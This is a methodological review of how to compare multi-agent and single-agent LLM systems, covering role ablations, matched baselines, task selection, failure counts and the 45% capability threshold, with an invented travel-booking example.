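# Comparing multi-agent and single-agent LLM systems: the baselines, failure counts and tests that a specialisation claim needs

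## What is compared and what is claimed

In a multi-agent LLM system, several copies of a large language model (LLM), or several different models, exchange messages to complete one task. For example, one copy might plan the work, another carry out the plan and another check the result. In a single-agent system, one model does everything. Developers use both designs for programming, web research, financial analysis and customer service. Researchers compare them because a multi-agent system makes more model calls, and so usually costs more to run.

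Multi-agent systems do not consistently outperform single-agent ones. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks. Relative to a single model, the teams' average scores ranged from 80.8% higher on financial analysis to 70.0% lower on a planning task. Even when a team scores higher, the score alone does not show whether the separate roles caused the gain.

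### Agents, teams and roles

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Token counts roughly measure how much work a model did, and providers commonly charge by the token. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads the task and the record so far, reasons about the next step, calls a tool such as a web search or a database query, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it stops. The text available to the model at a given moment is its context. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines an agent as a triple (*b*, *p*, *τ*), where *b* is the underlying model, *p* is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and *τ* is the set of tools the agent may call.

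In a single-agent system, one agent does the whole task in one continuous context. Kim and colleagues make explicit that an agent that drafts, criticises and revises an answer still counts as a single agent, because all of this happens inside one decision loop. In a multi-agent system, or team, several agents with separate contexts exchange messages to do one task. What one agent has read reaches another only through a message or a shared record. According to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, most teams use the same base model for every agent, so their "specialists" have all had the same training and differ only in prompts, tools and position in the workflow.

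A role is the part of the work and decisions that the developer assigns to one agent. The simplest way to assign a role is by prompt. For example, the planner prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) includes the line "Do NOT execute the task yourself." Tools and permissions can also set a role. In the customer-service team in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), only one agent could read or change the database. A message format can do the same. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of a team in which the planning agent had to fill in a form with no field for a final answer.

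These methods differ in how strictly they keep an agent within its role. Leaving a field out of a form makes one kind of overstepping impossible, while a prompt only asks the model to refrain, so a model told to plan may still solve the whole problem. Yang and colleagues also stress that assigning roles divides up decisions as well as work. In their team, the reviewing agent's approval determined when an answer was submitted for grading, and therefore how often the team learned that an answer was wrong.

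A job title alone may do very little to improve a model's output. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026), one model wrote machine-learning programs under titles such as "data scientist" and "engineer". On one dataset, the programs' F1 score, an accuracy measure here scored from 0 to 100, was 41.9 under every title and with no title. When the prompt included an expert's procedure, the score rose to 96 without a title and 100 with one. Each configuration ran only once, so the four-point difference may be noise, but the procedure clearly accounted for most of the gain.

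Four team layouts recur in the literature:

- Independent workers: several agents work in parallel without contact, and a final step merges their results.
- Orchestrator with workers: one agent, the orchestrator, splits up the task, hands the parts to other agents and combines what they return.
- Peer debate: the agents exchange answers and criticisms for several rounds, and the system takes the answer on which they settle.
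- Planner–executor–reviewer: a Planner breaks the problem into steps, an Executor carries them out, and a Reviewer criticises the result and approves it or sends it back.

Real systems mix these. Yang and Shi's system had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent, and a policy advisor that the orchestrator could consult.

Each attempt at a task leaves a trace, the full record of messages, tool calls and results. The trace is different from the outcome. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by reporting that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The distinction matters even more for a team of agents, because the trace may also contain a Reviewer's message that everything is in order.

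### Outcome, specialisation and prevention

Papers on multi-agent systems make three kinds of claim, often in the same paragraph. An outcome claim is that the team scores higher than a single agent. A specialisation claim is that the division into roles causes the higher score. A prevention claim is that the design prevents a named kind of failure or makes it rarer.

The outcome claim requires the least evidence. Both systems must attempt the same tasks, the same grader must apply the same standard to the results, and the gap between them must be larger than chance variation would explain. The cause of the gap doesn't have to be known. This may be enough for someone who is choosing between two finished products and knows the price of each.

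A higher score is not enough to support a claim about roles. In *ST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, a single agent running GPT-5 scored 11.0 out of 100 on 492 test queries. Nine of ten automatically designed teams scored higher, and the best reached 32.0. But among runs that produced realistic output, the strongest teams met about the same share of the numerical targets as the single agent, typically between 50% and 58%. The teams scored higher mainly because they reached a usable result more often. Specialist analysis could in principle have helped them do that, but so could an extra attempt or a step that repairs a crashed program, and the score does not distinguish between these causes.

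To support a specialisation claim, an experiment must show that the agents divide the work as assigned and that this division raises the score. This requires a role ablation, which changes the roles and holds the rest of the system fixed. Evidence of the division alone is easy to mistake for evidence of the whole claim. *CoEvolve* (2026) describes a team of three agents with different personas, including a methodical planner and a critical evaluator, whose behaviour broadly matched the descriptions. The paper rightly adds that this match does not establish that the personas caused the behaviour. Even a real division of labour may not raise the score. When Yang and colleagues deleted the role instructions from their team, the division of labour largely disappeared, but the accuracy of the first submitted answers did not fall.

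*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that agents with focused roles and tailored prompts "consistently outperform generalist agents on complex tasks". This comparison changes both the roles and the prompts. If the generalist's prompt was written with less care, the focused agents could perform better even if focus itself had no effect.

A prevention claim is about one kind of failure, so a total score cannot establish whether it is true. A team can solve more tasks overall while making one dangerous error as often as before. It can also prevent an error while solving fewer tasks. For example, a Reviewer that refused every database change would prevent all unauthorised changes but fail every customer entitled to one. Researchers making a prevention claim have to identify the failure, report how many test cases gave it a chance to occur, and compare how often it occurs with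 and without the design feature that supposedly prevents it. They must also show that whoever counted the failures could detect them.

Yang and Shi's study comes close to this standard. One reason to add agents to a customer-service system is to catch wrongful writes, which are database changes that are not part of handling the request correctly. Yang and Shi counted these in 1,950 simulated conversations per system and found 55 for the single agent and 43 for the team. Without the single agent's count, readers could not tell whether the extra agents helped. The estimated change was −0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +1.2, so they report no detectable reduction. By their definition, a wrongful write was possible in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, 16 of the 50 telecom tasks and only 3 of the 50 retail tasks.

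Other prevention claims have weaker evidence. *PublicAgent* (2025), which presents a team of agents for analysing public data, concludes from runs with one agent removed that each agent addresses a distinct failure mode. Removing the agent that finds the data, or the one that analyses it, often left the system with no meaningful output (243 to 280 cases), while removing the agent that writes the report only made the output worse. But removing an agent removes its work as well as its role. The counts therefore show that the pipeline needs some agent to find and analyse the data, but not whether a single agent doing all the stages would fail more often.

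*Mingbird* (2026), which describes control software for a single agent running on a small model, is more careful with similar evidence. The software includes a gate that stops the agent from finishing while, for example, a required file is missing or a test is failing. The gate intervened at least once in 40 cases, and only 4 cases ended below half credit, whereas each of the rival systems had between 23 and 44 such results with no crash or timeout to explain them. Records of a check intervening are better evidence than an absence of failures. Even so, the paper calls its failure counts "incidence, not causal attribution" and treats them as a reason to run an experiment on the mechanism.

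Supporting a prevention claim does not establish the other two claims either. A check can catch a rare error without changing the average score. It can also work for reasons that have little to do with specialist roles. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can refuse a forbidden database command as well as a reviewing agent can.

### What else differs besides the roles

The baseline is the system against which the researchers compare the team. In an ideal test of specialisation it would differ from the team in its roles and in nothing else. Kim and colleagues complain that existing evaluations compare designs with different prompts, tools or computing budgets. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, make the same point about medical teams, where a multi-agent version typically brings more generated answers, larger contexts, a supervisor, new prompts and sometimes a search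 of the medical literature all at once. The usual differences are these:

- Tokens. Each agent reads its own instructions and the others' messages, and writes messages of its own. In Yang and Shi's main comparison the team wrote between 2.8 and 6.1 times as many tokens per conversation as the single agent, going by medians.
- Calls. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, points out, *K* agents working for *T* rounds make roughly *K* × *T* model calls where a single agent may make one.
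- Tools. The team may have a search engine, a calculator or a test runner that the baseline lacks.
- Prompt tuning. Developers may have revised the team's prompts for weeks and written the baseline's in an afternoon.
- Retries. A Reviewer that sends a draft back gives the team a second attempt.
- Feedback. The team may learn from a test or an outside grader that its answer was wrong, and get a chance to correct it.
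- Models. One of the team's agents may run on a stronger model than the baseline does.

Any of these differences can raise a team's score even if specialisation contributes nothing. The most familiar is unequal computing effort. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) attributes many reported team gains to computation and context rather than to team design. The differences can also lower the team's score. In Yang and Shi's study, the orchestrator had to plan without seeing the definitions of the database tools, which only the database agent had, and only 680 of its 2,744 orders to change the database went through exactly as issued. The team's poor scores therefore reflect one way of dividing the work, and a design that shared the tool definitions might do better.

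### An invented example

The following case is invented, and its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A travel company wants to automate the handling of customer requests that involve its bookings database. Its developers build a team with a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, and test it on 200 requests. For comparison they run one agent, called once per request, with no second attempt. The team solves 140 requests (70%) and the single agent solves 124 (62%). Because both systems faced the same requests, the developers can also sort the results by request:

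| Invented example: number of requests | Single agent solves it | Single agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team solves it | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Team fails | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The team uses 18,000 tokens per request and the single agent uses 3,000. The developers also check the team's runs for unauthorised changes to bookings and find none. Only 60 of the 200 requests could have led to such a change. (The team also failed 60 requests, but that is a separate count.) Nobody counts unauthorised changes in the single agent's runs.

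In an invented evaluation report, the developers make one claim of each kind. Their outcome claim is that the team handles customer requests better than a single agent, since it solved 140 requests and the single agent solved 124. Their specialisation claim is that this gain comes from dividing the work among a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer. Their prevention claim is that the Reviewer "prevents" unauthorised changes, which they base on having seen none.

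## Choosing tasks and models for the comparison

If the travel company's developers had tested a different 200 requests, the same two systems could have produced a much larger lead for the team of agents, or no lead. Four properties of a task affect the result most: whether the work splits into parts that agents can do separately, how many tools it needs, how much text an agent has to read, and how often a single agent already succeeds. Researchers who choose tasks after seeing some of the results can favour either system.

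### The same teams on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues posted their study in December 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of it in 2026. They tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each one as a single agent and in four kinds of team: independent workers, an orchestrator with workers, peer debate, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's workers could also message each other. Each team had three working agents. In the independent team, the final step only joined the three outputs, without voting on or comparing them.

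Four of the six benchmarks used all nine models, which gives 180 configurations. The design lists eight models for the other two, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7, and these add 80 more. Task prompts and tools were the same in every configuration, and the researchers also tried to equalise the computing budget. Average scores, as the share of tasks solved, were as follows:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
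|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (an analyst's questions about companies) | 0.349 | Orchestrator, 0.631 (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages) | 0.318 | Debate, 0.347 (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Workbench (office tasks such as email and calendars) | 0.629 | Debate, 0.664 (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | Independent, 0.350 (+1.7%) | Orchestrator, 0.278 (−19.2%) |
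| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs in real software) | 0.522 | Hybrid, 0.511 (−2.1%) | Independent, 0.444 (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in the game Minecraft) | 0.568 | Hybrid, 0.346 (−39.1%) | Independent, 0.170 (−70.0%) |

The percentages are relative to the single agent's score, so the same change in points gives a larger percentage where that score is low. The best gain on Finance Agent (+80.8%) is 28 percentage points, while the worst loss on PlanCraft (−70.0%) is 40.

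The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, which describes none of the six benchmarks well. Every kind of team beat a single agent by more than half on Finance Agent and lost by more than a third on PlanCraft. Two papers using the same models and team designs could therefore have reached opposite conclusions if each had tested on only one of these benchmarks.

### Work that splits and work that does not

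Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a task decomposes into subtasks, and they illustrate this with traces from both benchmarks. In one PlanCraft task, the goal is to make a stone block called a diorite wall. The single agent looks up the recipe (six pieces of diorite in a two-by-three grid), moves the diorite into the grid and crafts the wall. The orchestrator team splits this work among three agents. One researches the recipe, although looking it up is instantaneous, and another checks the inventory, although every agent can already see it. Only the third agent's job, crafting the wall, is necessary. The messages between the agents take up tokens they could have used for the task.

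The Finance Agent example concerns a company merger. The single agent searches the news and gets superficial results, then searches company filings without much depth, and spends its next five turns following one lead after another. In the team, one agent covers news and regulation, a second covers the filings, and a third covers the effect on operations. The orchestrator combines their findings. None of the three agents needs another's result before starting.

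These traces make the explanation plausible, but they are only examples, and the paper doesn't report how many runs followed each pattern. The merger trace also doesn't show whether the separate subjects mattered or whether three searches were simply better than one.

Kim and colleagues tried to measure task structure with a "domain complexity" score from 0 to 1, but it barely distinguishes Finance Agent (0.407) from PlanCraft (0.419). The score also depends partly on how badly teams did on each benchmark, so nobody could calculate it before running the teams. Someone planning a comparison has to judge separability from the task itself, by writing out the steps and marking those that depend on the result of an earlier one.

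It also matters whether the agents start with different information. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *X*₀ the material that every agent receives, and *X*₁ to *X*ₖ the private material that only one agent receives. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if the private material adds no information about the answer once the shared material is known (*I*(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *X*₀) = 0), then no conversation between the agents can add any either. The agents may still do better by talking, because talking applies more computation to the same material, but a single agent can use more computation too.

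Splitting the evidence between agents does not guarantee a gain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested debate on Hidden Profile tasks, in which each agent sees only part of the evidence. The agents did worse than random guessing among the four options.

Some tasks can be divided between agents but produce parts that conflict when combined. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a study in which pairs of agents shared the work on more than 650 programming tasks. Each agent could edit code, run commands and message its partner, and the researchers then merged the two pieces of work and tested the result. According to Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, today's best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share the work. The study's paper, *CooperBench* (2026), compares the pairs with a single agent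 given the same total workload.

Letting the agents message each other made almost no difference. In one exchange, an agent warned its partner that adding two particular pieces of code would cause a merge conflict, and the partner replied that it would add the complete section, including both pieces. Stanford HAI also reports that the researchers chose the tasks for their potential for conflict. The result is therefore good evidence that pairs of agents handle overlapping edits badly, but it doesn't measure how much worse pairs would do on ordinary programming work, much of which may not overlap.

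### Tool count

The effect of tools is less clear. Kim and colleagues report that inefficient teams do worse on tasks with many tools, with a regression coefficient of −0.096 and a *p*-value of 0.002. But their six benchmarks provide only six tool counts, from 2 to 16. When they allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark, the *p*-value rose to 0.205. The averages don't follow tool count in any simple way either. On Workbench, with 16 tools, most teams came within about 6% of the single agent, while on Terminal-Bench, with 2 tools, the orchestrator team scored 19% lower than the single agent.

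A large toolset can also hurt the single agent. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes an agent that picks from a library of skills instead of handing work to specialists. The agent performed nearly as well as a team with far fewer tokens, but its choices got worse once the library passed a certain size, mainly because some skills were easy to confuse. A task with thirty similar tools might therefore favour a team in which each agent has five of them. Researchers should report both the number of tools and how similar they are.

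### How well one agent already does

The best-known result from Kim and colleagues is that adding agents tends to help when a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks, and tends to hurt when it solves more. The idea is that a strong agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead.

The number comes from a regression that predicts a system's score from the model, the task and the team design. In standardised units, the coefficient for the number of agents is 0.040, and the coefficient for the number of agents multiplied by the single-agent score is −0.236. If *P* is the single-agent score in standard deviations from its average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*. This is zero at *P* = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a raw score of about 45%.

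They then checked the threshold on 16 pairs of a model and a benchmark, eight from SWE-bench Verified and eight from Terminal-Bench. In 15 of the 16 (94%), the threshold correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 65% alone and 70% in the debate team. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the threshold a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

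Even as a practical rule, the threshold has weaknesses. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, so any variable that differs mainly between benchmarks has closer to six observations than 260. Correcting for this clustering raises the *p*-value of the −0.236 term from 0.004 to 0.105. The 0.040 term is not distinguishable from zero even without the correction, and the threshold is the ratio of these two terms. Kim and colleagues point out that the single-agent score itself remains a significant predictor, but this shows only that systems score higher on tasks where one agent scores higher.

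The check on 16 pairs also has problems. Each configuration ran on only 20 tasks, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±20 points, and GPT-5's five-point gain amounts to one task. The regression that produced the coefficients above used the same configurations, so the check did not test them on new data. The check also chose the best of four teams after seeing the results, which a developer who must pick a team in advance cannot do. For the orchestrator team alone, the published scores give 12 correct predictions, 2 wrong ones and 2 ties.

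That choice also moves the threshold. A straight line through the 16 pairs reaches zero gain at a single-agent score of about 49% using the best team in each pair, and about 35% using the average of the four. The researchers used identical prompts throughout and did not tune them for any model or team. This keeps prompt differences from affecting the comparison, but better prompts could move the threshold again.

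### How much of the pattern is arithmetic

Even if teams had no real tendency to help weak agents more than strong ones, a plot of gain against single-agent score would usually slope downwards. The single-agent score appears on both axes. If *S* is the single-agent score and *T* the team's score, the gain is *T* − *S*, and the slope of the gain against *S* is

Cov(*T*, *S*) / Var(*S*) − 1.

This is negative unless the team's score rises at least one point for every point the single agent's score rises, and chance alone prevents that. Suppose a single agent and a team would each solve 45% of tasks in the long run, and each attempts 20 tasks. If the single agent is unlucky and solves 7 (35%), the team is expected to score 10 points higher. If the single agent is lucky and solves 11 (55%), the team is expected to score 10 points lower. The threshold would seem to hold in both cases, although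 the two systems are equally good.

Across the 16 pairs, the average gain of the four teams falls by about 0.48 points for each extra point of single-agent score. With 20 tasks per score, a rough calculation puts chance at about a fifth of the variance in the single-agent scores, which could produce a slope of about −0.2 without any real effect. The contribution of chance is probably smaller, because both systems attempted the same 20 tasks and some of the luck was common to both. So arithmetic plausibly explains some of the slope, but not all of it. It also makes the threshold's 15 correct predictions out of 16 weaker evidence than the reported *p*-value below 0.001 suggests, because that value is calculated as if the threshold would otherwise be right half the time.

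The regression has a related problem because it uses the single-agent score as a predictor and also includes the single-agent runs among the scores it predicts. For those runs, the predictor and the predicted score rise together by construction. If the teams' scores follow the single agent's less closely, whatever the reason, this pushes the −0.236 term downwards.

A real threshold is still possible. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models a simple form of debate in which, each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to a right one with probability *a*, and an agent with a right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. More debate lowers accuracy whenever the starting accuracy is above *a* / (*a* + *b*). This threshold is 67% if *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, and 33% if the values are swapped. So there is reason to expect strong agents to gain less from debate, but no reason to expect the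 threshold to be 45% for every task and team.

Researchers can avoid the artefact by measuring the single agent's ability on data they don't use to calculate the gain. Yang and Shi did this when they tested the threshold on customer-service tasks, measuring each model's ability in the other service domains. Their slope was −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to +0.68, which is compatible with both a steep decline and no decline.

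### Newer models

Yang and Shi's test included newer models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5, and the threshold wrongly predicted a gain for two model–domain pairs. The team lost by 13 and 22 points on those pairs, and by an average of 28 points over the 12 pairs in the main analysis. This was the team whose orchestrator could not see the tool definitions, so the threshold was tested with a handicapped team.

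They also found that the language model playing the customer in these tests, which belongs to neither system, can affect the comparison. In one pair near the 45% mark, the team and the single agent tied with one simulated customer, but the team led by 10 points with another. Anyone who tests agents on conversations should therefore fix the simulated customer in advance and, if possible, repeat some of the runs with a second one.

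Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, conclude that a model has to reach a minimum level of ability before a team adds anything. They ran a single agent and teams of three, five and seven on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. With GPT-5-mini, the success rates were 29.6%, 34.1%, 34.8% and 31.5%, in that order. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, they were 9.7%, 9.0%, 10.5% and 10.5%. By the 45% rule, both models should have benefited from teams, but GPT-5-nano's success rate barely changed.

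In that study, GPT-5-mini solved about four more tasks out of 89 with three agents than with one. When the researchers counted the share of unit tests passed instead of tasks fully solved, the relative gain fell from 15.2% to 3.0%. The seven-agent team hit the benchmark's time limits about 50 times per run, against about 3 for the single agent. The team might have kept its lead on tasks with looser limits.

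Sander and colleagues also ran a much stronger model, GPT-5.3-Codex, but only in the five-agent team, where it solved 71.5% of the tasks. That score is in the middle of the public results for agents that use this model, so the team design is competitive. But it doesn't show whether the team did better than GPT-5.3-Codex would have done alone with the same tools. To test that, a comparison has to run every model in both designs.

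A comparison needs to run the single agent itself, because models with the same score on a general capability index can perform differently on the task. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models with the same index score on BrowseComp-Plus. Alone, GPT-5.2 solved 45% of the tasks, Gemini 3.0 Pro 36% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 34%. The best team for each model solved between 48% and 50%. The relative gain was 7% for GPT-5.2 and around 40% for the two Gemini models, and this difference came almost entirely from the single-agent scores. The regression had also predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models, but it wasn't the best for any of them.

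Losses for one set of team designs do not rule out gains for another. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents and expect coordination overhead to limit larger groups. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains that continue up to 128 agents, and attributes the earlier limits to agents reading an unbounded amount of each other's output. Its agents publish messages to a shared store. Because they have no assigned jobs, the gains, if they are confirmed, support large teams but not specialisation.

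### Tasks made harder on purpose

Many benchmarks may be too easy to show what a multi-agent system can add. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 methods for generating multi-agent workflows and counted 121 cases of a method being evaluated on a dataset. In 85 of them, the dataset consisted of single maths questions, short factual questions or small coding problems, which one competent agent can answer in one pass.

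They then compared a single agent with a team on questions about long documents, using the same model and computing budget. On 200 questions from MMLongBench-Doc, the single agent scored 48.0% and the team 40.5%. On 200 questions from DocFinQA, a set of financial questions, the single agent scored 38% and the team 33%. But when they made MMLongBench-Doc harder, the single agent scored 12.3% and the team 51.6%.

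Three fixed rules make the datasets harder. The first puts several questions about the same document into a single task. The second combines several questions that each have their own document. The third keeps one question but hides its document among others. The harder tasks contain more text than the model can use well at once, and the agent has to decide what to read and in what order. A team can give each document to a different agent, so no agent has to hold all the text.

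The result is credible as an answer to the narrower question of whether a team helps when the material is too much for one context and comes in separable pieces. Some real work is like that, such as comparing five annual reports. But the researchers built separability into two of the three rules, so the team's advantage can't show how often real tasks have this structure. Guo and colleagues treat the finding as an "existence result", not as a measure of how often hardening reverses an outcome. The advantage also does not require specialists. A single agent that read one document at a time, took notes and cleared its context might recover much of the loss.

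The scores before and after hardening are also difficult to compare. The team scored 11 points higher on the hardened version, which was meant to be harder. The samples differ, and the hardened version gives partial credit for some overlapping answers in bundled questions, which may explain part of the rise. The two systems can be safely compared only on the same version.

At least these rules do not depend on which questions the single agent got wrong. If researchers instead keep only the tasks that a single agent fails and call the result a hard benchmark, they guarantee a win for the team. In the invented example, the single agent failed 76 requests and the team solved 40 of these. On those 76 alone, the team would score 53% and the single agent 0%. Keeping only the 60 requests that the team failed would reverse the result, with the single agent scoring 40% and the team 0%. Neither comparison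 shows which system is better. Dropping tasks as "too easy" because the baseline solved them in a trial run introduces a milder form of the same bias.

### A rule for choosing the tasks

The following procedure avoids most of these problems:

1. Describe the work that the claim is about, and draw the tasks from it at random or by a written rule. If the claim is about teams in general, include both separable and sequential work.
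2. Before any run, label each task by whether its parts depend on each other, how many tools it needs and how similar they are, and whether its material fits comfortably in one context.
3. Estimate how well a single agent does on separate trial tasks. If it solves nearly all or almost none of them, choose a harder or easier source of tasks, but do not remove individual tasks because of who solved them.
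4. If the tasks need hardening, apply one rule to all of them and report the results on the original version too.
5. Run every model in both designs, including the model that will be used in practice.
6. Fix the list, and report the result for each label as well as the total.

In the invented example, the developers draw their 200 requests at random from the previous year's. Before the runs, they label 80 as separable, such as a request to rebook several travellers on unrelated trips. The other 120 are sequential: the agent has to find a booking, check its fare rules and then change it. The invented results are:

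| Invented example | Requests | Team solves | Single agent solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | 80 | 62 (77.5%) | 44 (55%) |
| Sequential | 120 | 78 (65%) | 80 (66.7%) |
| Total | 200 | 140 (70%) | 124 (62%) |

The team's whole lead of 16 requests comes from the separable ones. At the same success rates, its lead would have been about 35 if the test set had contained 160 separable requests, and one or two if it had contained 20. The 45% threshold would not have helped here, since the single agent solves 62% overall and the team still comes out ahead. The developers can keep their outcome claim for the company's own mix of requests, as long as that mix stays roughly the same. These results give no reason to expect a gain for a company whose customers mostly change one booking at a time.

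## Choosing the single-agent baselines

A team of agents can beat one single-agent system and lose to another on the same tasks. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put more than 20 published methods into one codebase and ran the general-purpose ones on the same ten benchmarks. With Llama-3.3-70B, six of nine teams had a higher average score than one plain model call, but only three beat self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen. With Qwen-2.5-72B, three teams beat the single call and none beat self-consistency.

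Self-consistency is a good baseline for a team with roles and messages because its attempts use neither, although Huang and colleagues list it as a multi-agent method. A reader who saw only the single-call baseline would have credited several of these teams with a gain that a simple vote also delivers.

A specialisation claim therefore needs a series of baselines, each of which tests a different rival explanation for the team's lead:

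| Baseline | What it gets | What the team's lead cannot be due to, if the team still wins |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The task and one attempt | The model's ability to do the task unaided |
| Same tools and retry loop | The team's tools, error messages and number of retries | Better tools or second chances |
| Whole budget | As much computation as the whole team | More computation |
| Repeated attempts | Several independent attempts and a vote or selector | Having several answers to choose from |
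| Every role in one conversation | The team's prompts, in the team's order | The written procedure alone |
| Best member model | The strongest of the team's models, working alone | One strong model in the mix |

If any of these baselines matches the team, separate specialists are not needed to reach that score. Even if the team beats them all, a role ablation is needed to show that the roles cause the gain. The single call is the weakest baseline, but it takes little compute, and comparing the team with it measures the combined effect of all the additions.

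### Equal tools and equal scoring

The baseline should have the same tools as the team, and the same program should load the tasks and score the answers. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchAgent, a framework built for this purpose. Every system uses the same model (GPT-4.1), task files, tools, answer format and scorer, and the framework logs messages and tokens the same way for each. It does not give a system another try when the scorer marks its answer wrong.

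Fu and colleagues rebuilt six published team designs inside the framework. They ran each one, and a single agent, three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks:

| System | Tasks solved | Tokens relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 |
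| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent, and it did so in all three runs. The first version of *Do More Agents Help?*, from June 2026, had reported only that at most one of the six was ahead. EvoAgent solved about 101 more tasks per run than the single agent, and about 65 of these came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. EvoAgent is the only one of the six that searches for better prompts for its agents, while the single agent keeps one generic instruction, which begins "Answer this question correctly." EvoAgent's lead could therefore come from the prompt search and not from teamwork. Giving the single agent the same prompt search would test this.

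The five losses don't all mean the same thing. Jarvis and CAMEL used about a third of the single agent's tokens, so they might have done better with more. ChatEval and LLM-Debate used more tokens than the single agent and still scored lower. In one ChatEval run, Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer on 371 school maths problems. The discussion changed 36 answers from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right.

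The single agent in this study could also hand web research to a search helper, so it was not strictly one agent in one context. This matters mainly for HotpotQA, because the other nine benchmarks allowed only a Python interpreter.

Fu and colleagues also tested a team of agents inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The team had a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer, all running on GPT-4.1. It solved 66.7% of the 165 validation tasks in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web search and reading files, while BenchAgent's single agent solved 37.6%. But Claude Code has its own tools, batching and limits, which a single agent inside Claude Code would also have had. Without that single-agent baseline, the 29-point gap can't be attributed to the team, and Fu and colleagues don't attribute it to any particular feature.

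Which system wins can also depend on the scoring rule. Huang and colleagues compared five scoring protocols on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A team called MAV came first under one protocol and tenth under another. Another team, AgentVerse, scored 79.0% with a language-model grader but 25.6% with a rule that matches text. The language-model graders agreed with human judges more than 98% of the time, and the best rule-based method only 65%. If developers wrote a team's prompts to suit a strict text-matching rule, the single-agent baseline needs the same formatting instructions.

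### The same retry loop

In *ST-Bench*, the teams beat a single GPT-5 agent mainly because they produced usable results more often. A result counted as usable if it contained only finite numbers, with at least one above zero and no −1, a common placeholder for failure. W4S produced usable results most often, on 38.2% of the test queries.

The single agent had only one turn. According to *ST-Bench*, its score depended mostly on whether that attempt computed realistic numbers. It scored lower on the tasks labelled easy (4.3) than on those labelled hard (17.4). A program that crashes because of a misspelt column name produces no numbers, but an agent that can read the error message and run the program again will often fix the mistake without help from a specialist.

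The missing baseline is one GPT-5 agent that is allowed to run its program, read the error, repair the program and run it again, as many times as the team does. If this agent produces usable results about as often as the team, retries are enough to explain the gain. If it still falls well short, some other feature of the team is helping. The extra running time need not be large. W4S took 1.85 times as long as the single agent, so even one further attempt would make their running times roughly equal.

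The gains by task type count slightly against the retry explanation. *ST-Bench* labels 14 of its 100 tasks as tests of error recovery, and the gain on these was 17.1 points, the smallest for any label, compared with 35.2 points on data preparation. But each figure uses the best of the ten team configurations, picked after the results were known, and the labels describe the tasks, not where the single agent's programs crashed.

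The team-building methods could also test and revise their designs on training and validation queries, while the single agent was not tuned. A second new baseline should therefore have both the retry loop and a prompt tuned on the same queries.

### Several attempts and a way to choose

Repeated attempts help only if the system has a way to pick a good one. A majority vote works for short answers that a program can compare. For a report or a piece of software, the system needs a selector, such as a set of tests or a language model that judges the candidates.

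The baseline should use the team's own selector wherever possible, because the choice of selector can decide the comparison. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a team of different models did far better than a team of identical ones when a judge picked the best answer, but had no advantage under majority voting. Merging the answers into one was worse still, and lost to a single-model baseline more than 80% of the time. If the team has a judge and the baseline has only a vote, the experiment partly measures the value of the judge.

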